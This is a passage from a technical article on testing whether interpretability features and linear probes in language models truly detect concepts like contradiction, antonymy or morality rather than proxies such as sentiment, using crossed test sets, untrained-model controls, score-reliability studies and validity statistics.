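2. Count how often it fires without the concept and how often it stays silent when the concept is present.
3. Write conflict items from the description and test the feature on them.
4. Repeat the tests with features from an untrained copy of the model.

### Looking beyond the strongest examples

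Researchers knew the danger of relying on top examples before sparse autoencoders became popular. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined single *neurons*, the individual numbers in BERT's activations. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed between datasets. Among Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with dates of historical events, and in novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and cases.

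In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a direction has a special role in the model. Each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across four text collections, so the researchers recommend using several collections.

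A description can also be tested on text that activates the feature only weakly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that descriptions scored much lower on random text fragments than on a mixture of random and top fragments, although its features still scored higher than the alternatives. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into bins by how strongly they activate a feature, with an extra bin for documents that don't activate it, and gives the describing model examples from every bin. A model then uses the description to predict which bin each of 50 other documents came from. This test would expose a description that fits only the extremes, but not one that labels a tone feature "contradiction" if tone and contradiction rise and fall together in the documents.

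### Counting hits and misses in four cells

For the second check, the crossed pairs are more useful. These are invented counts for a feature described as "contradiction":

| | Pairs | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, opposite sentiment | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Contradiction, same sentiment | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| No contradiction, opposite sentiment | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| No contradiction, same sentiment | 100 | 5 | 95 |

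*Precision* is the share of firings that fit the description, and *recall* is the share of fitting pairs on which the feature fires. For "contradiction", recall is 90% when the tones clash and 15% when they match. The feature fires on 190 pairs in all, and 105 of them are contradictions, so its overall precision is 55%. We can calculate the same figures for the rival description "clash of tone", and for the set with 80% agreement if the feature fires at the same rates in each cell:

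| Description | Precision, crossed set | Recall, crossed set | Precision, 80% agreement | Recall, 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Contradiction" | 55% | 52.5% | 79% | 75% |
| "Clash of tone" | 89% | 85% | 93% | 88% |

On the set with 80% agreement, "contradiction" looks like a slightly imprecise description of the right concept. On the crossed set, it is barely better than chance, while "clash of tone" still fits well. Contradiction does seem to make some difference, since the feature fires 10 percentage points more often on contradictions than on other pairs with the same tone pattern, but with 100 pairs per cell, that is only about two standard errors.

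Low recall is easy to overlook because top examples include only texts on which the feature fired. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini write new texts similar to a feature's own examples and checked whether the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features with high description scores, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation doesn't seem to explain these failures, since human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real ones.

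One known reason a feature can fail to fire on text that fits its description is *absorption*, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one. For example, an algebra feature may fire instead of a mathematics feature. A real contradiction feature could likewise fail to fire on mismatched numbers because another feature covers them. The test also can't distinguish contradiction from complaint if all of a feature's examples are complaints, because the imitations will be complaints too and the feature can fire on every one without detecting contradiction.

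### Writing conflict items from the description

Ma and colleagues applied the third check to features that seemed to detect reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they took the 100 features that best separated worked-out reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted into the web text a few of the words or phrases that activated each feature most strongly. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 main combinations, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations).

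For features that didn't respond, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, for example text with a planning phrase like "Let's break down". It had to activate the feature to more than half its previous maximum. The second was a paraphrase of real reasoning that kept the meaning but reduced the activation to below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a reasoning feature.

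The result is a strong reason for caution about descriptions based on contrasts between two kinds of text. It is weaker evidence of how often the features err, because the model searching for counterexamples had up to ten rounds to find them. A tester who uses this method should also run it on a feature whose description is certainly right, to check that a good feature can pass. Ma and colleagues also note that the models they studied may spread information about reasoning over many features.

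A feature described as "the text contradicts itself" should fire on contradictions that contain no complaint, such as "The room was delightfully warm all night and delightfully cool all night", but not on complaints that contain no contradiction, such as "The room was lovely but dreadfully expensive." Testers should write many examples of both kinds and report how often the feature fires on each, instead of stopping at the first few failures.

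### Comparing with an untrained model

A feature can be easy to describe even if the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of features from the trained and random models scored about equally well. The results overlapped in the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, and differed more in small models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector.

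The likely reason is that even a random network preserves information about which word it is processing. A feature that fires only on "dreadful" is easy to describe, and its firing is easy to predict. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models tended to fire on one or a few particular words. In the trained models, features fired on a wider range of words in later layers.

A tester can train an autoencoder on an untrained copy of the model, pick the features that best separate contradictions from other pairs, and test them on the crossed set. If they do as well as the supposed contradiction feature, single words probably explain both results. If they do worse, the trained model's feature reflects something the model learned, which may still be sentiment.

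### What description scores measure

Most projects have far too many features for hand-made tests, so a second language model scores the descriptions. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four current methods:

| Method | What the scoring model does with the description | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly each word activates the feature | Correlation with the real activations |
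| Detection | Decides which texts activate the feature | AUROC |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked words in a text fit the description | AUROC |
| Purity | Labels how well each text fits the description | Whether the best-fitting texts have the highest activations |

The scoring was repeated with other text collections, samples, models writing the descriptions, and wordings. Reliability here means the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout. When only the wording of the description changed, its reliability was 0.24 in one model and 0.27 in the other. Detection was the most stable, with 0.82 and 0.93 in the same test, but a new random sample of texts brought even detection down to 0.18 and 0.07. Averages over many features stayed fairly steady, but an audit of one supposed contradiction feature depends on that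 feature's score alone, which is much less trustworthy than a project's average.

Some test items can also be answered without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public collection of features. In most activating examples, the word with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle, whereas the marks in the other examples almost never fell there. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on activating and other examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

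Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the program code. If the marks in the non-activating examples were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880. A rule that only counted the reconstructed marks, ignoring their positions, scored 0.969. The scoring models rarely followed the middle-word cue in the few items where it gave the wrong answer, so these results don't show that the models relied on such shortcuts. Still, the results mean that a score of 0.838 doesn't prove a description is good.

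Chen recommends reporting two baselines with every score: the score of the best rule that ignores the description, and the score when descriptions are shuffled between features. In simulation on natural text without the position cue, one scorer's correlation was 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. Shuffled descriptions are too easy to beat for our problem, because even a wrong description such as "contradiction" will predict a tone feature better than an unrelated one such as "French place names". Testers should therefore also score the rival description on the same items. With the invented counts above, a scorer that applied each description perfectly would have a balanced accuracy of 0.78 for "contradiction" and 0.91 for "clash of tone" on the set with 80% agreement, and 0.55 and 0.88 on the crossed set.

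### One feature behind several probes

Features can also show what a probe responds to. The August 2026 study *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traced four probes in Gemma-2-2B, for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, back to transcoder features. It then predicted each probe's score on 100 prompts from which features were present. Several features mattered to two probes, though the study lists none that mattered to all four. A plus sign means that the feature went with a higher probe score:

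| Feature | Toxicity | Sentiment | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Suggested description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1/F3872 | − | | + | | well-formed analytic language |
| L0/F16252 and L5/F9293 | − | | | + | neutral, factual statements |
| L5/F11818 | | − | + | | analytical or critical language |
| L9/F15693 | | | − | + | attributed factual claims |

A feature like L5/F11818 could make a reasoning probe respond to criticism. The evidence for this is weak, because the features explained at most 23% of the variation in the sentiment scores and 14% in the reasoning scores. The signs also show only associations across 100 prompts.

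The descriptions vary with the data. In its discussion of toxicity, the study describes L0/F4345 as a detector of expletives and slurs. For the sentiment data, where the same feature is present in 87 of 100 prompts, the description is a detector of film-review style. L1/F3007 has three descriptions: names and academic institutions, attributed factual claims, and French names and text. Each description may fit the examples at hand, as the patterns for neuron 221 did.

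The study also ablated features that contributed to a probe's score but not to the model's next word. For sentiment, this lowered the average probe score from 28.3 to −12.1 and never changed the next word. These features help explain the probe's score, but this test gives no evidence that the model uses them to answer.

### Do antonym features detect opposites or polarity?

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) comes closest to testing features for a conceptual relation. Diera and Scherp took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from the dictionary database WordNet, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put them into neutral sentences such as "The word happy relates to sad". They then trained linear probes to sort the pairs into the five groups, with no word appearing in both the training and the test pairs.

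They also trained a probe on sparse autoencoder features and selected those with the largest weights for each relation, 256 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted these features into unrelated pairs, or removed them from pairs that had the relation:

| Relation | Example | Best probe accuracy | Change towards the relation after insertion | Pairs lost after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | happy, sad | 98% | 79 points | 62% |
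| Hyponymy (more specific) | dog, beagle | 84% | 75 points | 41% |
| Hypernymy (more general) | dog, animal | 75% | 69 points | 35% |
| Synonymy | happy, joyful | 74% | 66 points | 24% |

Changing random features had less than a tenth of the effect. Diera and Scherp make clear that all these effects are on the probe's answer, not the model's. They also chose the features using the probe's own weights, so changing those features was almost bound to move the probe's answer more than changing random ones. The interventions show which features the probe relies on, but not whether those features represent antonymy.

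Lexical polarity could explain part of the antonym result. "Happy" and "sad" have opposite polarity, "happy" and "joyful" have the same polarity, and "dog" and "beagle" are both nearly neutral. This cue remains even when training and testing use different words. Polarity alone is unlikely to give 98%, though, since many antonyms, such as "buy" and "sell", aren't clearly positive or negative. Negative prefixes, as in "ability" and "inability", are another possible cue.

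*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that a baseline with one fixed vector per word did better on antonymy than three language models. This adds to the suspicion that much of the task can be done with word-level information. The result is compatible with a polarity cue, but fixed vectors also contain much other information about a word.

Diera and Scherp did run a conflict test for the two hierarchical relations. When they swapped the words, so that the correct label changed from one relation to the other, accuracy in Llama fell from 89% to 65% for hyponymy and from 88% to 81% for hypernymy. They did not cross antonymy with polarity, which would take pairs like these:

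| | Opposite polarity | Same or no polarity |
|---|---|---|
| **Antonyms** | happy, sad | buy, sell |
| **Not antonyms** | friendly, ugly | happy, joyful |

A probe that relies on sentiment polarity would label "friendly" and "ugly" as antonyms and miss "buy" and "sell". Testers should balance word class and prefixes across the four cells, then record how often the selected antonym features fire in each cell.

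## Weighing the results of an audit

Detectors usually pass some tests and fail others, so testers need a way to turn mixed results into a claim. In an example with invented numbers, a linear probe on one layer of a language model is trained to find contradictions between sentences about hotel rooms. It correctly classifies 91% of new pairs from the same reviews. Half of these pairs are contradictions, and the tones clash in 80% of the contradictions and 20% of the other pairs. The testers have also written a crossed set of 800 pairs, with 200 for each combination of logical relation (contradiction or not) and tone (clashing or not).

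### One detector, four tests

| | On the reviews | On the crossed set |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier given one sentence | 58% | 51% |
| Classifier given only sentiment scores | 80% | 50% |
| The detector | 91% | 94% on agreeing items, 79% on conflict items |

The fourth test is an intervention on 200 inputs. Swapping in a clash of tone changes the model's answer to "Can both sentences be true?" in 5% of cases. Swapping in a contradiction changes it in 70%, and swapping a random subspace of the same size changes it in 2%. The tone swap changes the answer to "Do both sentences have the same tone?" in 88% of cases, so it transferred the tone.

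A detector that relied only on tone would get every conflict item wrong, so this one must use something else. The 15-point gap between agreeing and conflict items suggests that tone determines about 15% of its answers. Its accuracy in each category is consistent with this estimate. The detector is right on 95% of contradictions with a clash of tone but 76% of those without, and on 93% of compatible pairs without a clash but 82% of those with one.

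The audit indicates that the detector mostly follows contradiction in sentences about hotel rooms, but also relies somewhat on tone. The swaps show that the model uses information about contradiction when asked whether both sentences can be true. They are evidence about the detector only if the swapped subspace contains the direction that the probe reads.

### Changing one result at a time

If the detector got only 20% of the conflict items right, it would still score 79% on the reviews, almost the same as the sentiment scores alone, and we would conclude that it follows tone on roughly three pairs in four. The swap results could stay the same, because a model can use contradiction even when a badly trained probe tracks tone.

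If the one-sentence classifier scored 76% on the crossed set, the wording of single sentences would be enough to predict most of the labels. The detector's 79% on conflict items would then be no evidence that it compares sentences, and the testers would have to rewrite the set.

The sentiment-only classifier could also do well on the crossed set if the writers crossed the direction of sentiment but not its strength. "Lovely" and "dreadful" are further apart than "lovely" and "a little expensive". If sentiment usually differs more in the contradictions than in the other pairs, the classifier can use the size of the difference. If it scored, say, 74%, the detector's lead over it would shrink from 36.5 points to 12.5.

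Now suppose that swapping in a contradiction changed the model's answer in only 3% of cases. The detector would work as well as before, but the testers could no longer conclude that the model uses the information the detector picks up, or that it doesn't. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a house set alight by a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time. Preventing one wouldn't have saved the house, although both were burning it. Likewise, the model may hold a second copy of the information, which the swap left unchanged. Gupta and colleagues similarly hold that failed steering weakens a causal claim without refuting a feature's usefulness for detection.

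If the tone swap changed the model's answer about contradiction in 60% of cases, its answers would depend largely on tone. The detector would then be more reliable than those answers, which is a good reason to keep it.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| High accuracy on ordinary data, no other test | Something in the activations predicts these labels |
| High accuracy on ordinary data, but no better than a sentiment-only or one-sentence classifier | None about the relation, since a proxy would do as well |
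| High on agreeing items, far below 50% on conflict items | The detector follows sentiment |
| Well above 50% on both, with a clear gap | It follows the relation and partly sentiment |
| Well above 50% on both, with almost no gap | Sentiment doesn't explain its accuracy on texts worded like these |
| The same on new topics and on a second author's items | It follows the relation, or something that went with the relation in all of these texts |
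| The same, and swapping the relation changes the model's answer while swapping sentiment doesn't | The model also uses the relation to answer that question |
| An interval for conflict items that runs from below 50% to above the pass mark | None yet |

### How many conflict items are enough

The last row is common because conflict items are expensive to write. The usual 95% interval for an accuracy p measured on n items is

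p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a detector gets 60% of 50 conflict items correct, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 46% to 74%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. With 400 items, the interval narrows to about 55% to 65%. If the detector's true accuracy is 60%, an audit needs about 200 conflict items to have a four-in-five chance of producing an interval that excludes 50%. If its true accuracy is 55%, the audit needs about 800.

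The formula also gives intervals that are too narrow for small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated many tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a detector gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The *Wilson interval*, which the paper recommends along with Bayesian intervals, gives 84% to 100%.

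Items built from the same anchor sentence make matters worse, because a detector that misreads the anchor tends to get all of its variants wrong. If each anchor has m conflict items and their results have a correlation of r, then n items are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent ones. With four conflict items per anchor and a correlation of 0.2, 400 items count as 250, and the interval around 60% widens to between 54% and 66%. New anchors therefore help more than new variants of old ones.

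### Deciding what counts as a pass

Someone who has just spent months on the detector will probably accept a gap of 15 points between agreeing and conflict items. If the testers had written down beforehand that the gap must be under 10 points, the detector would have failed.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results can also inflate a probe's score. Suppose a probe does no better than chance at any of a model's 32 layers, and its errors at different layers are unrelated. On 50 conflict items, the best layer will typically score about 65%. The effect is smaller in practice because real layers make similar errors, but testers should still use other data to choose the layer. They should also name the proxies in advance. With ten candidate proxies and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% if the tests are independent.

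For *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) wrote down their hypotheses, their analyses and how they would interpret each possible outcome before running any model on their new test pairs. They also set the rule for discarding pairs before collecting any ratings. Without such a rule, researchers may be tempted to re-examine the pairs that the detector got wrong and discard them as ambiguous.

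Planning an audit in advance doesn't protect it against the habits of whoever writes the items. Frias tried to repair the similarity check for rewritten instructions by giving a classifier both the similarity score and the word overlap. The pass mark was 0.70 on texts written in a separate session, without access to the project's texts or code, and Frias predicted the repair would reach it. The repair scored 0.750 on the project's texts but 0.533 on the separate ones, where guessing gives 0.5.

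The drop probably occurred because the link between wording and meaning had changed. Faithful rewrites had a word overlap with the original of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. The sets contain only five and ten faithful rewrites, so chance may explain part of the drop. Still, a team that had tested only on its own texts would have adopted the repair. A second author should therefore get the definitions of the relation and the proxy, but not the first author's items or the detector's results.

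### Following one construct and not its rival

Psychologists have also faced this problem. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a measure must agree with independent measures of the same construct (*convergent validity*) without agreeing too closely with measures of a different one (*discriminant validity*). They therefore wanted researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods.

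The classic example of a test failing to distinguish its trait from another is a test of social intelligence, whose validity R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary subtests correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, and at 0.29 to 0.40 with other types of subtest from a general test of mental alertness. The subtests were thus more closely related to mental alertness than to each other, and gave no evidence that social intelligence is a separate trait.

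For a contradiction probe, the same comparison would use a tone probe at the same layer and the model's direct answers to questions about contradiction. The contradiction probe should agree more with the answers than with the tone probe, because the answers also measure contradiction, while the tone probe shares only its method.

What counts as "too closely" depends on how closely the two constructs go together in the data. These are the correlations for the illustrative detector and for two extreme ones:

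| | Reviews: contradiction | Reviews: clash of tone | Crossed set: contradiction | Crossed set: clash of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative detector | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Perfect contradiction detector | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pure tone detector | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Even a perfect contradiction detector has a correlation of 0.60 with tone on the reviews, so a correlation of 0.59 there doesn't show that a model detects only sentiment. On the crossed set, any clear correlation with tone is a fault.

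Researchers rarely carry out this half of the test. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 influential papers that measure social concepts in text. Of these, 11 offered partial evidence of discriminant validity and 6 offered none. The paper recommends two regressions. One predicts the detector's score from the suspected proxies, and the other checks whether the score still helps to predict human labels once the proxies are included.

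The two regressions can support different conclusions, as they did for a detector of gratitude in online comments. Topic alone explained 78% of the variation in the detector's scores, which suggests that it was tracking a proxy. But adding the scores to the proxies raised the AUROC for the human labels from 0.966 to 0.983, so the scores also contained information that the proxies lacked. The topic measure was built from word frequencies and must have included words like "thanks", which are a large part of how people express gratitude. A high figure in the first regression is therefore a reason to suspect a proxy, but not proof of one. The detector's errors are more informative, since one false alarm was a sarcastic "thank you" followed by an insult.

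Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns the idea into a significance test of whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than a forbidden one, after separate calibration for each. In an example on admissions, an algorithm passed with gender as the forbidden outcome but not with race. Coston treats a failure to pass as inconclusive because there may be too little data. A detector can also pass while relying partly on tone. On the crossed set, the illustrative detector's answers match contradiction 86.5% of the time and the clash of tone 57.5%, so it would pass easily.

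### Concepts that contain an evaluation

All of this assumes that sentiment is not part of the target concept. That is true of contradiction but not of cruelty, because calling an act cruel condemns it. If a cruelty detector fails after testers remove all negative sentiment from the activations, they may have removed part of the concept of cruelty.

Removing evaluation from a model's activations makes sense when it isn't part of the concept being tested. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked models to rate the grammar of 68 sentences that varied independently in moral value and grammatical correctness. Morality and grammar ratings were almost uncorrelated in people (0.05), but had a correlation of 0.46 in Qwen2.5-7B. The model rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. Reversing the activations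 along a moral direction reduced this confusion without losing any part of the concept of grammar, since grammar doesn't include moral value.

For cruelty, the better test compares cases that are equally unpleasant but differ in cruelty:

- "The boy twisted the cat's leg to hear it scream."
- "The vet straightened the cat's broken leg and it screamed."
- "The cat caught its leg in the door and screamed."

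Readers may find the first sentence more unpleasant because it is cruel, which makes it hard to match all three exactly for unpleasantness. Testers can instead make the other two more unpleasant, for instance by having the cat lose its leg. If the detector still gives the boy's act the highest score, unpleasantness can't be the reason.

Harmfulness is easier to separate from tone, because harmful advice can sound cheerful:

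| | Unpleasant tone | Pleasant tone |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | "Insulin is a miserable burden, so stop taking it." | "Enjoy your freedom and stop taking insulin!" |
| **Harmless** | "Diabetes can blind or kill you, so keep taking insulin." | "Enjoy your holiday and keep taking insulin!" |

The study by Liga and colleagues shows how much depends on the comparison cases. They found *attention heads*, the units that move information between words, that affect how 14 models complete sentences ending in "is morally". Neutral control sentences alone would have made these heads look specifically moral. To test whether they are, the study compared moral pairs with pairs about imprudence, bad manners, ugliness and poor reasoning. The heads' share of the total effect was the same for both kinds (a ratio of 1.00), and nearly the same without the word "morally" (0.90). Without that word, the share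 was also as large for pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to a person.

In these models, a moral judgement seems to be mostly general evaluation, with a small contribution from information about morality in particular. It would therefore be just as wrong to treat general evaluation as a mere proxy and remove it. On a separate collection of moral scenarios, removing ten of these heads reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. The models also usually identify which standard applies to a case, favouring the human annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time when asked. In seven of eight models, removing the direction for the moral category weakened moral judgements by 2% to 11%, and other judgements by less or not at all.

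### What does passing prove?

Even if a detector passes on the crossed sets, the second author's items and the swaps, some researchers would still not say that it detects contradiction, because some untested correlate always remains. Their best argument is that, for any finite test, some rival property matches the relation on every item but differs from it elsewhere, such as "a contradiction if the text is about hotels, and otherwise a clash of tone". More hotel items can't expose a detector that follows this property. The problem also arises in practice, as the lie detector that passed three tests and failed a fourth showed. Von Klinski and colleagues expect many more such correlates, and warn that their own improved probe may fail on some of them.

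The other side replies that all detection works through correlates. Yetman's example is the first visual area of the brain, whose cells respond directly to patterns of light on the retina. The brain still uses their signals as information about objects, and nobody concludes that people can't see objects. "Not all correlations are spurious", Yetman writes in answer to Levinstein and Herrmann's doubts about truth probes. On this view, a state inside a model represents a property if it carries usable information about that property and helps cause behaviour that stays reliable when conditions change. The account relies mainly on robust generalisation, but Yetman doesn't think behaviour alone can establish that a state represents a property, which is why interventions matter.

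How robust the behaviour has to be depends on what we want to explain. Yetman remarks that we don't test whether someone is good at making friends by seeing whether they can befriend jellyfish. Likewise, a detector that works only on hotel reviews might be enough for a hotel, but not for someone who wants to know whether a model grasps contradiction in general.

*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that most sciences use "spurious" for correlations that aren't causal. By that definition, testers have to work out what causes what before they can call a correlation spurious. For contradiction, they can often do this by editing the text. Adding "not" to one of two identical statements makes them contradict each other, so a detector that responds to "not" in that position is using part of what creates the relation. If a detector responds to an edit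 that changes only the tone, that response is a fault.

The second side seems right that a leftover correlate is not an objection in itself. A critic should be able to describe texts in which the correlate and the relation don't occur together, and those texts should matter for the detector's use. The hotel property above meets both conditions if someone wants to run the detector on medical reports. The best evidence for this side is a detector that works in conditions its training data lacked, as the lie probe trained on decorrelated facts did on role-play.

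But the first side is right that a few passes show little. Coston cites the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of *severe testing*, on which a claim gains credibility only by passing a test that would probably have exposed a flaw. By a rough calculation, if testers could draw correlates at random from all those that matter, a detector that passed three tests might still fail on up to 63% of the rest, at 95% confidence. After 20 straight passes, the limit would be 14%. In reality, testers choose the correlates they can think of, so the true figure could be higher.
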